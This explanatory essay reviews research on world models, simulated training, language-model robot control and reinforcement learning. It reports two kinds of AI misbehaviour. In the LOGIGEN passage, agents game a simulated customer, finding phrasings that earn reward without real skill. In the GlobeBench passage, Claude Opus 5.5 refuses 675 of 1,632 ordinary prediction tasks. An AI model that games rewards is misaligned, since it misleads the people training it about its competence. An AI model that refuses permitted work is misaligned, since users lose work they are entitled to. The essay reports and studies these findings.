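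Better test games can expose such errors. In a small game that Aguilar Martín built for the purpose, a faulty simulator passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it was used to play. Replacing one random game with one played by a competent player revealed the fault, but this requires someone who can already play the real game well.

### Imagining what happens next

Most activities have no complete rulebook to turn into code, but a language model can still predict in words what an action will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested such predictions in several text environments. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the environment's actual response exactly:

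| Predictor | Household tasks | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on recorded sessions | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79% |

Claude's general knowledge gave it a reasonable start, and three demonstrations helped in two of the environments. But a much smaller model did far better after training on 40,000 recorded sessions (70,000 for the shop). *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, calls this gap between prompted and fine-tuned simulators one of the field's most consistent findings.

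Newer models still make many errors on harder cases. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the history of a session with a piece of software, a game or another system, and asked them to predict how the system would respond to one more action. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.13%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.35%, but it refused 675 of the 1,632 tasks and got about 45% of the rest right.

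Models scored 43.49% on average when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when it changed things it didn't name, such as records that depend on a deleted one. Nearly all of those harder tasks also depended on an event more than 40 turns earlier, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from tracing side effects and how much from remembering a long history. On tasks with both features, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.5%, while the median for the other 19 models was 2.2%. This ability is improving quickly, at least in the strongest model.

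#### How errors grow

Rehearsal usually requires a chain of predictions, each building on the last. If each step were 95% accurate and errors were independent, only about 13% of 40-step chains would be correct throughout.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could predict how six small software services would behave after a change. Each model received the full source code, a record of earlier requests, and one change to the code or the stored data, then had to predict the responses to 40 further requests. In one case, the change made a counter reject any request to add 1. Requests to add 1 and then 3 would previously have brought the count to 4. Now the service rejects the first request and the count reaches only 3, so a model that misses the rejection will also get the next response wrong.

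The models predicted between 54.3% and 61.7% of the changed responses correctly when they saw the correct answer after every prediction, but only between 24.8% and 33.2% when they had to rely on their own earlier predictions. No model predicted all 40 responses correctly in more than 1.2% of cases. The four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, were not the strongest of late 2026. An agent could also have got every answer right by running the code.

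Errors do not always grow as a simulation runs. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned world models and found that errors grew exponentially in one of them, which based each prediction only on the previous state. Li and colleagues had agents choose sequences of actions inside their fine-tuned simulators, then replayed those sequences in the real environments. In household tasks, the replayed sequences succeeded 96% as often as agents acting in the real environment from the start. In the online shop, the figure was only 67%, because the simulator could not predict what a search would return. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's figure from 56% to nearly 100%.

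A simulator can also help an agent that is already working in the real environment. Li and colleagues let shopping agents check a purchase in the simulator before paying, because they could not undo the purchase. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.73% to 33.33%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%.

### Training on invented experience

If a simulator is good enough, its output could also replace real practice in training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained web and household agents by RL with a language model playing the part of the environment. It produced each new page or scene and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers then tested the agents in the real environments. The success rates for an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, using one of their two RL methods, were:

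| Training | Shopping (WebShop) | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Varied websites (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| Simulated steps only | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
| Simulated steps, then 5,000 real ones | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

Simulated practice clearly transferred, but across three agents and both training methods, it did worse than real practice in all six comparisons on household tasks and in four of six on shopping. It did better on WebArena, where real training is slow and the sites are hard to reset. The paper's text gives a success rate there of above 30%, but its results table shows between 9.1% and 14.5% for agents trained only in simulation. Combining simulation with a short period of real practice often worked best, much as reading a description shortened the training Pangolin needed.

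"Simulated steps only" describes the agent's own training. The model simulating the environment had been trained on recorded sessions from the real environments, so the agent learned indirectly from other agents' practice. Li and colleagues also found that an agent learned as much about science tasks from 1,000 simulated sessions as from 1,000 real ones, but their simulator had been trained on 40,000 real sessions.

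A simulator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere to be useful. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that search agents scored 50.3% after training in a simulation designed to expose their weaknesses, and 45.6% after training with a live search engine. Agents trained in entirely fictional worlds also improved at real searches. Yet Saban and colleagues found that the version of Qwen-AgentWorld they tested predicted only 14.46% of their cases correctly. An agent can learn to compare sources and refine a query even if the facts on the simulated pages are invented, as long as the pages respond to queries in roughly the right way.

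Training can also teach an agent to exploit the simulator's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned customer service by talking to a language model playing the customer. When the simulated customer's replies varied little, the agents earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate benchmark. The paper attributes this to the agents finding phrasings that reliably drew favourable replies from that particular model. Making the customer's replies more varied reduced the problem.

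### Diamonds without playing

Minecraft shows how far training inside a learned world model can go. To get a diamond, a player who starts with nothing must gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds without interacting with the game during training. It learned in three stages:

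- A network watched 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and learned to predict the video that would follow each action.
- The researchers extended this network to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
- The agent practised by RL on video that the network generated, with the network also supplying the rewards.

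Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in about seven of 1,000 hour-long test games (0.7%). It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games, and a stone pickaxe, an earlier step, in more than 90%. Practice in the generated video improved on imitation alone, especially for harder items. Dreamer 4 can therefore obtain a diamond, but a single attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

The agent learned how Minecraft works from recordings of people playing, including their successes and mistakes, and not from any written descriptions. The researchers also gave it the order of the intermediate goals during the test, which a written guide could provide. For comparison, they fine-tuned Gemma 3, a model with broad knowledge from text and images, to imitate the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, more often than a network trained from scratch to imitate them, so general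 knowledge helped. But the video-prediction network did better still when trained to imitate the players.

The world model learned much of what it needed from video without any record of the players' actions. When the researchers supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the accuracy of its predictions improved at least 85% as much as when they supplied all the actions. The model could also apply what it had learned about actions to the Nether, an underworld of lava, after seeing video of the Nether without actions, but its predictions there were poor when it had seen no Nether video at all.

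The researchers also trained the network's predictions on an even sample of play, not on the extra clips of successful tasks, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". A world model trained mostly on successful play could learn to predict that almost any attempt succeeds, and practising inside it would do little to improve an agent.

### Mental practice in people

People also improve by rehearsing in their heads, though less than they do through physical practice, according to a 1994 meta-analysis by James Driskell and colleagues. The benefit was larger for tasks that required more thinking, and it faded within weeks. Novices gained more from imagining mental tasks than physical ones, while experienced people gained about equally from both. One plausible reason is that novices lack an accurate sense of how the movement should feel, so they can't rehearse it as well.

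The comparison is loose, since a person has a lifetime of physical experience and a language model has none. But for both, rehearsal teaches only what the simulator gets right. With correct rules for Connect Four, rehearsal can turn a short description of the game into strong play that the description doesn't cover. A model that has only read about pruning pear trees could imagine pruning a thousand of them, but if it is wrong about which branches will bear fruit, its imagined results will be based on the same mistake and will seem to confirm it.

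## From language to robot movement

Pruning a real pear tree also takes movement, and a written description covers some parts of that much better than others. A robot doing the job would have to work at three levels:

- planning, which means deciding which cuts to make and in what order;
- choosing targets in space, such as the point on a branch where the blades should close;
- continuous motor control, which means adjusting the force at each joint many times a second as the arm swings, meets a twig and bends it.

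Gardening books cover the planning in detail. They also describe the targets, such as a cut just above an outward-facing bud, but the robot still has to find that bud in a camera image. They don't cover the forces, which depend on the weight and motors of the particular arm.

Early systems used language models mainly for planning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, describes how SayCan (2022) chose from a fixed set of skills the robot had already learned. SayCan scored how well each skill's description suited the instruction, weighted that score by the skill's estimated chance of success in the current situation, and ran the highest-scoring skill. In Code as Policies (2023), a language model wrote a Python program that located objects, calculated positions and called ready-made movement commands. RT-2, a Google system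 from the same year, was an early vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Such networks learn the movements from recordings of robots.

### Writing the robot's program

The ready-made commands in a system like Code as Policies may do much of the work. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested this by taking the commands away. They gave 12 language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, seven simulated tasks that ranged from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. The models wrote each program in a single pass, under four conditions:

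- high-level movement commands, with the exact position of every object supplied by the simulator;
- the same commands, but with a camera to locate the objects;
- only low-level functions, such as one that calculates the joint angles for a given gripper position, with examples of their use;
- the same low-level functions, with written descriptions but no examples.

Average success fell from each condition to the next, and crashed programs explain only part of the drop. The last step removed just the examples, so the models used a function less well when they had only read what it does.

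Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote their own programs with the same functions. These programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched them in a single pass. But the authors had run and debugged their programs to reach that rate, while the models wrote theirs without feedback from running them, so the comparison reflects the value of debugging as well as expertise.

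Most models did better when they could read their program's output and error messages and then write more code. Adding raw camera images made them do worse, perhaps because models rarely train on code and pictures of its physical effects together. They did better when another model instead described in words what had changed in the scene. With that help, Gemini 3 Pro did better with the low-level functions than it had in a single pass with the high-level commands.

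Fu and colleagues then built an agent that combined this feedback with several drafts of each program and a library of nine helper functions. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The researchers describe the agent as training-free, and they did not change its weights. But the helper functions came from programs that had succeeded at the same seven tasks, so the agent benefited from earlier practice.

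Feedback also helps because the physical situation changes during an attempt. In one simulated task, a wheeled robot had to find a radio and pick it up. The human-written program often drove the robot so close that the radio left the camera's view, and it succeeded in 36% of 25 trials. The agent could detect this and move the robot to get a better view, and it succeeded in 56%.

This kind of feedback can be wrong. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that judge from images whether a robot has succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Checking a robot's work from camera images is much less dependable than the automatic tests that programmers use.

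Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, measured the value of feedback with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models used a fixed set of tools that each carried out a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. In one condition, the model inspected the scene and then wrote a program that ran without further input from the model. In the other, it chose each tool after seeing the result of the last one. The models succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts when they wrote the program in advance and in 28 of 50 when they chose each tool as they went.

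### Choosing where the gripper goes

A general model can also choose each small movement itself, without a program. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that can read images. The model issued commands to move the gripper, such as "move forward by 12.20mm", and to rotate or close it. Ordinary control software turned each command into joint movements. After every short batch of commands, the model received new images and the gripper's measured position. The same model also planned the task, checked for mistakes and judged whether each stage was complete.

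The researchers used simulated household tasks and then altered them. The table compares MotorMind with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence:

| Success rate | Original tasks | Instruction reworded | Objects altered | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on these tasks | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| π0.5, not fine-tuned on them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
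| MotorMind | 66.7% | 58.3% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% |

After fine-tuning on the tasks, π0.5 was almost perfectly reliable, but not when the objects were moved or the request changed. MotorMind had no training on the tasks and was much less reliable on the original versions, but it handled both changes better. Its general knowledge seems to have helped more with flexibility than with precision. MotorMind also took nearly four minutes per attempt on the original tasks, compared with six seconds for π0.5.

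MotorMind's success rate on the original tasks fell from 66.7% to 36.7% when it couldn't change its plan, and rose to 83.3% when it used GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model. On a real robot arm, the Qwen version put a cube, an ear of corn or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 trials. In half of those trials, a person moved or replaced things during the attempt. Its errors in simulation were most often about the scene, such as aiming at the wrong object or place. It also often declared a task complete too early.

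Several research groups have tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model line, in a similar role. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it used two real robot arms to fold a T-shirt into a square, fold a towel into quarters and stack towel rolls into a pyramid. It had only one or two runs at each task, too few to show how often it would succeed. Ge and colleagues cite a test by the group Robocurve in which the model placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 trials, taking an average of two and a half minutes per trial.

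It did much worse on harder tasks. Ge and colleagues had four models perform five simulated tasks, including pouring, folding clothes and swapping blocks, by specifying where the robot's fingertips should go. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16% of its attempts, and the four models together succeeded in 18%. When the models could instead call tools for complete motions, they succeeded in 53%. One of the four, Claude Fable 5.1, had written most of those tools beforehand, but it had tested and revised them using feedback from the simulator and guidance from a person.

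Even with the tools, the models were poor at choosing targets. A person who used the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts. The gap was largest for folding clothes, where the person succeeded in four of five attempts and the models in five of 40. In most of the failures by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the model aimed the first grip at the very tip of a sleeve, and the fingers closed on nothing. The tools could fold a shirt, and the models surely knew that the sleeves fold in, but they often did not know which point in the image to grip. This weakness may depend on the equipment, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eight of ten trials when it folded clothes on a real robot with the same kind of tools.

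A general model can also share the work with a trained one. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra acting alone with a hybrid in which π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps and GPT-6 Astra either lets the first few run or substitutes a short correction. In the hybrid, 85.6% of the steps followed π0.5's proposals, and GPT-6 Astra supplied or corrected the other 14.4%. These shares don't measure how much each model contributed, because one correction at the right moment can save an attempt. An overview of this research, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), cites another evaluation that found GPT-6 Astra strong at interpreting meaning and weak at precise control.

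Somewhat older models did far worse at moving a gripper directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models attempt simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping the right object but still rarely finished the task. MotorMind scored much higher on related tasks, but it used a different model and much more supporting software, so the results don't show which difference mattered most.

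### Controlling the joints

A fixed robot arm can wait while a model computes the next movement, but a standing robot will fall over. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. Models without extended reasoning took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision, so they would have to be roughly 200 to 400 times faster.

The models still mostly failed when the researchers paused the simulation during each decision, so speed was not the only problem. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot balanced by setting its joints directly but could not make it stand up. No model got a humanoid robot with 29 joints to stand up from the ground, whether by direct control, by writing a control program or by training a controller.

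Models did better with the four-legged robot when they wrote a program to control its joints. The best programs balanced it for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. This is evidence that knowledge from text can extend to motor control, since the program had to turn sensor readings into forces. But only a few models balanced the robot robustly on their first attempt, and the researchers reset it between tries. When they also started the robot in random positions, including on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

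Berman and colleagues used simpler tasks to test whether newer models started with more knowledge or learned more from their attempts. One was balancing a pendulum, a standard exercise that probably appears many times in their training data. Another was a new pinball-like game in which the model controls flippers to keep a ball in the air. On both, most newer models did about as well as older ones on the first try but improved more on later tries. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, with many strong first attempts at the pendulum.

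Robots can also come with a trained controller that handles the joints. When models only had to tell such a controller how fast to walk and turn, they could find objects and get through simple mazes, although the best average score across 11 navigation tasks was 54 out of 100. Models also completed far more kitchen tasks when they supervised a trained vision-language-action model than when they worked alone. The vision-language-action model did better overall without a supervisor, but the strongest supervisors helped it with tasks it could not do by itself.

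### Fetching a beach ball

In August 2025, Anthropic tested how much a model could help people make a commercial four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The robot's walking controller already worked. Eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, had a day to do it. One team of four could use Claude, whose strongest version was then Claude Opus 4.1, and the other team could use only the internet. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

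Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. There are several ways to connect, and some online advice about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, ruled out the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. However, that team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at tracking its position. Because the experiment compared only one team with Claude and one without, it can't separate the effect of Claude from differences between the people.

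Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone, because it also got stuck on connecting to the robot. In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported a repeat with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and the move to each new task. These were the total times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed:

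| | Time | Lines of code, whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7's times for most tasks varied little across three attempts. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general scaling, saying that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics abilities. The result is impressive, but the model had feedback as well as descriptions. It was connected to the robot, so it could run code, read errors and look at the sensor data. Much of its code worked the first time, so it may have needed this feedback less than the teams did, but the experiment did not test the model without it.

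Opus 4.7 could not get the ball back to the starting point. It moved the robot behind the ball and lined it up with the starting point, but then hit the ball with too little control. Steering a rolling ball requires noticing when it goes off course, working out how the last push caused this, and adjusting the next push. People could do this with the manufacturer's handheld controller after some practice.

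The human teams had also failed to write a program that fetched the ball, so this failure doesn't show a weakness specific to AI. A researcher with more robotics experience did write one, and Ilie and colleagues expect that current models could too, with more time and supporting software. None of the tasks required Opus 4.7 to control the robot's joints. It succeeded mostly at programming, and models are trained on a great deal of code and documentation.

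### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, combines general knowledge with practised movement in one system. It has about five billion parameters, most of them in a version of Google's Gemma 3 that had already been trained on text and images. A smaller network outputs movement commands in batches of 50, which cover about one second of motion on most of the company's robots.

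Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on recordings of many robots and tasks, on videos of people, and on general material from the web. In simplified form, the training on robot recordings reduces

−log p(a | o, C),

where a is the next stretch of recorded movement, o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors have recently registered, and C is the prompt. The prompt can include the overall task, the current step, a picture of the intended result, and labels for the recording's speed and quality. Each instruction in this data therefore comes with a movement that carries it out, which is exactly what a written manual lacks.

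The researchers then tried a task for which they had deliberately collected no recordings: cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. They gave the robot three kinds of help:

- With the bare instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it made a few false starts and did part of the task but did not finish, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own account.
- With a person giving instructions one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", it did much better.
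- After several coached attempts, the researchers used the instructions to train a version of the model that produced the next step itself. Across five new tasks, the robot then worked without a coach about as well as it had with one.

The coaching taught the robot which step to take next. It added no recordings of a person guiding the arms through the task, so the network that moved the arms relied on what it had already learned. The coaching clearly turned words into usable behaviour at the level of planning. But the coach chose instructions while watching the robot work, and a written recipe can't provide that feedback.

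In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a company researcher named Shi describes an early air-fryer experiment with a 5% success rate. She says the rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task. The paper's account of the air-fryer tests doesn't include these numbers, so they rest on her recollection, and she doesn't say how many trials there were. If the figures are right, the robot could already make the movements when its success rate was 5%. But the team presumably improved its explanation by watching attempts fail, so the 95% is not what a first written description would achieve.

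#### Had the robot practised this before?

Physical Intelligence searched its training data for anything similar. It found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home, and some material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company considers these quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees about the DROID clip, in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. With a sweet potato instead of the bottle, the clip would show much of the test task.

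The clip weakens the claim that the task was new, although a single clip of a different robot probably can't explain the whole performance, since the bare instruction was not enough and the test robot had to make its own movements. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks are absent from such a large collection, and that the model may be "remixing" skills from other situations. They reply that this is what generalising to new combinations means. Whether the model is remixing skills hardly matters to someone who wants a robot to use an air fryer, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether words alone could teach the robot a movement that none of its recordings contain.

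The best evidence that π0.7 does more than replay recordings comes from folding shirts. Nearly all of its training data for folding came from a small, light, two-armed robot. It then folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, the UR5e, and succeeded 80% of the time, although the researchers had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of controlling robots by hand, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts at folding with the same arms.

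π0.7 also changed its technique rather than simply copying the recorded motion. People controlling the small robot usually tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table, but on the large arms the model gripped it from directly above, which suits them better. However, its training data included the large arms doing other jobs, such as putting a bag into a backpack, so it had practised folding on one robot and moving on the other, and it combined the two. It also did better with generated pictures of how the shirt should look next, so some of the guidance came from images instead of words.

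### Recombining practised movements

The π0.7 results, including the model's reliability, fit the view that language selects and orders movements that a robot has already practised. The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. When Ai and colleagues retrained it without the fifth of its robot data that covered the most varied tasks, it did much worse on new short tasks than a version retrained without a random fifth. Apparently, practising a wider range of movements gives a robot more to combine when it follows instructions.

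The instruction "open the air fryer" was useful to π0.7 because the robot had already opened many other things. This is close to Carlotta Pavese's account of know-how, in which a description is enough for a system that can already perform every part. Earlier models from the same company received the same coaching and did very poorly, mainly because they did not follow the instructions well. A robot therefore needs a dependable connection between words and movements, as well as the movements themselves.

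MotorMind and GPT-6 Astra are the main exceptions, because they moved real arms without a network trained on recordings of the tasks. But engineers had already written software that could move the gripper to any reachable point, so the models only had to supply the points. The movements that language combines can therefore come from someone else's programming as well as from practice, but in both cases joint control comes from something other than the description.

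The programs that balanced the four-legged robot are the strongest evidence against this view, since the models wrote the part that controls the joints. But the task was short and well understood, and the simulator allowed repeated attempts. It is unclear how far this approach can go, though stronger models may extend it. It is limited in tasks where nobody can write down how the robot should respond to the forces it senses, such as easing a stiff drawer open without pulling the appliance off the counter.

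None of these experiments cleanly tests whether words can supply a missing movement. A researcher could test this by removing every recording of one kind of movement, such as twisting, from a model's training data and then verbally coaching the robot through unscrewing a jar. If it succeeded on the first attempt, the robot would have learned something from the description it could not have assembled from twists it had already practised.

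## What practice and feedback add to a described skill

Practice puts a learner in situations that a description leaves out, and feedback can teach it what to do in them. For example, a robot coached through unscrewing its first jar would soon meet problems the coach hadn't mentioned. The lid might stick, or the whole jar might turn with it.

### Situations that only practice reaches

The clearest mathematical account of this problem concerns imitation. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that copies an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations the expert visits. If J is the total expected cost, then

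J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every later step. The learner might first go wrong at any of T steps, and each mistake can add a loss of up to 1 for each remaining step. After a mistake, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples so far. After enough rounds, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards.

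In a training method called DAgger, an expert supplies the correct action for situations the program reaches on its own. For a 50-step task with an error rate of 0.001 per step, a program that only copies demonstrations can have an expected loss up to 2.5 higher than the expert's. With DAgger, that limit is about 0.25, assuming one mistake adds at most 5 to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Doubling the task's length raises the limits to 10 and 0.5. In a racing game, a program that copied a human driver kept falling off the track even as researchers added more recordings, which rarely showed the driver recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

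The quadratic bound is a worst case, and many copied policies do better. The linear bound requires an expert who can label any situation the learner reaches, a learner that can achieve a low error rate in those situations, and mistakes that are easy to undo. If one bad cut kills the pear tree, u can be as large as T, and the linear bound loses its advantage.

Neither result applies directly to text. A manual isn't a sample of an expert's actions, so it has no ε to measure, and a good manual explains what to do when something goes wrong. A language model may also work out a sensible response to a situation nobody described. But its mistakes still change the situations it faces next, and people who write instructions mostly describe the steps that work. Models in CTE-Bench showed a similar weakness, predicting a service's responses much less accurately when they had to build on their own earlier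 predictions.

### Catching a failure before the next step

Feedback can also stop an error from affecting later steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Now suppose the model notices every failure and can try each step up to three times. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2^3). The chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 92% (0.992^10), although the model is no better at any single try.

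This calculation assumes that tries are independent, that a failed try does no damage and that the model never misses a failure. If it notices only half of its failures and carries on after the others, each step succeeds 88.8% of the time and the whole task about 30%. If a failure comes from a misunderstanding that the model repeats on every try, retrying doesn't help, and the success rate for the whole task stays at 11%.

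GPT-4.1's portfolios are an example of the last problem. The model checked its work against the same faulty record of the client's limits that had caused the error. A useful check needs information that the original mistake hasn't affected, such as an error message from a program or the weight of the jar's lid in the robot's hand.

### How reinforcement learning makes a rare success common

Retrying within a session leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next session starts from the same 80%. Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise the success rate itself. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i gets an advantage

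A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4.

If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will have at least one success in about a third of its groups of eight, but at a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred will have any. Reading can therefore make practice much more productive. For example, descriptions of Pangolin led a model to try German before it had been rewarded for doing so.

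### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers agree that RL can make single attempts succeed more often, but not on whether it lets models solve problems that were previously out of reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems:

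| | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, best of 256 | New problems, one attempt | New problems, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

"Best of 256" is pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's success rate on single attempts but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. After step 150, most of the further gain was on problems the model had trained on. In a related comparison on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

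The original model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to 25 school-level problems it rarely got right, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. A model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tested, so the demonstrations had added something that RL had not.

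Even on this sceptical account, practice is valuable. Anyone who cannot pick out the one correct answer among 256 is much better off with a model that is right 28% of the time than with one that is right 10% of the time.

#### Getting the gain without training

If RL only makes a model favour answers it already tends to give, choosing better among the original model's answers should work as well as RL. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training or outside feedback. They drew answers with probability proportional to p(x)^4, where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives the whole answer x.

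If a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 61%, 19% and 19%. The two less likely answers might share a first word, which would then have a 60% chance, so sharpening one word at a time would usually lead away from the most likely answer. The method therefore works on whole answers. It can't compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so it approximates them by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point onwards and tending to keep the more likely version.

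On a standard mathematics test, this sampling method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after RL. On programming problems, the model scored 57.3% with the method, compared with 53.7% for the RL model, which had trained only on mathematics. The method generated about nine times as much text as ordinary sampling, although *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version more than ten times faster. A simpler change, making the model favour likelier words at each step, achieved much of the gain on the mathematics test, with a score of 69.0%.

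That result doesn't hold on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on 120 competition problems where RL had raised Qwen3-4B's single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The method did not consistently improve on always choosing the most likely next word.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the original and RL-trained models side by side. The original wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, the researchers used the RL model's choice. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just making the original model start with "Alright", as the RL model habitually did, recovered 35%. So the original model could write nearly all of a better solution but chose badly at a few points. The better choices couldn't be identified from its own probabilities and had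 to be learned through practice.

#### Finishing, reliability and reach

Some of what looks like better reasoning after reinforcement learning (RL) is the model finishing its answer within the length limit more often. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with the models they were trained from, which all already reasoned at length. Under a tight limit, about 82% of the change in score came from how often the model finished. On the problems where RL helped most under a tight limit, the original models' success rate rose from 44% to 80% when the limit was 16 times as long, which is higher than the 68% the RL models reached under the tight limit.

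When the original model already had enough room to finish its answers, RL mostly improved its reliability. All 16 RL models whose predecessors finished nearly every answer were correct more often on physics than those predecessors, by about three percentage points on average. Problems that only the RL model could solve added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang counted a problem as beyond the original model after only eight failed attempts, which should have made new abilities easier to find. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that apparently only the RL model had solved and confirmed just 3.5% of these cases.

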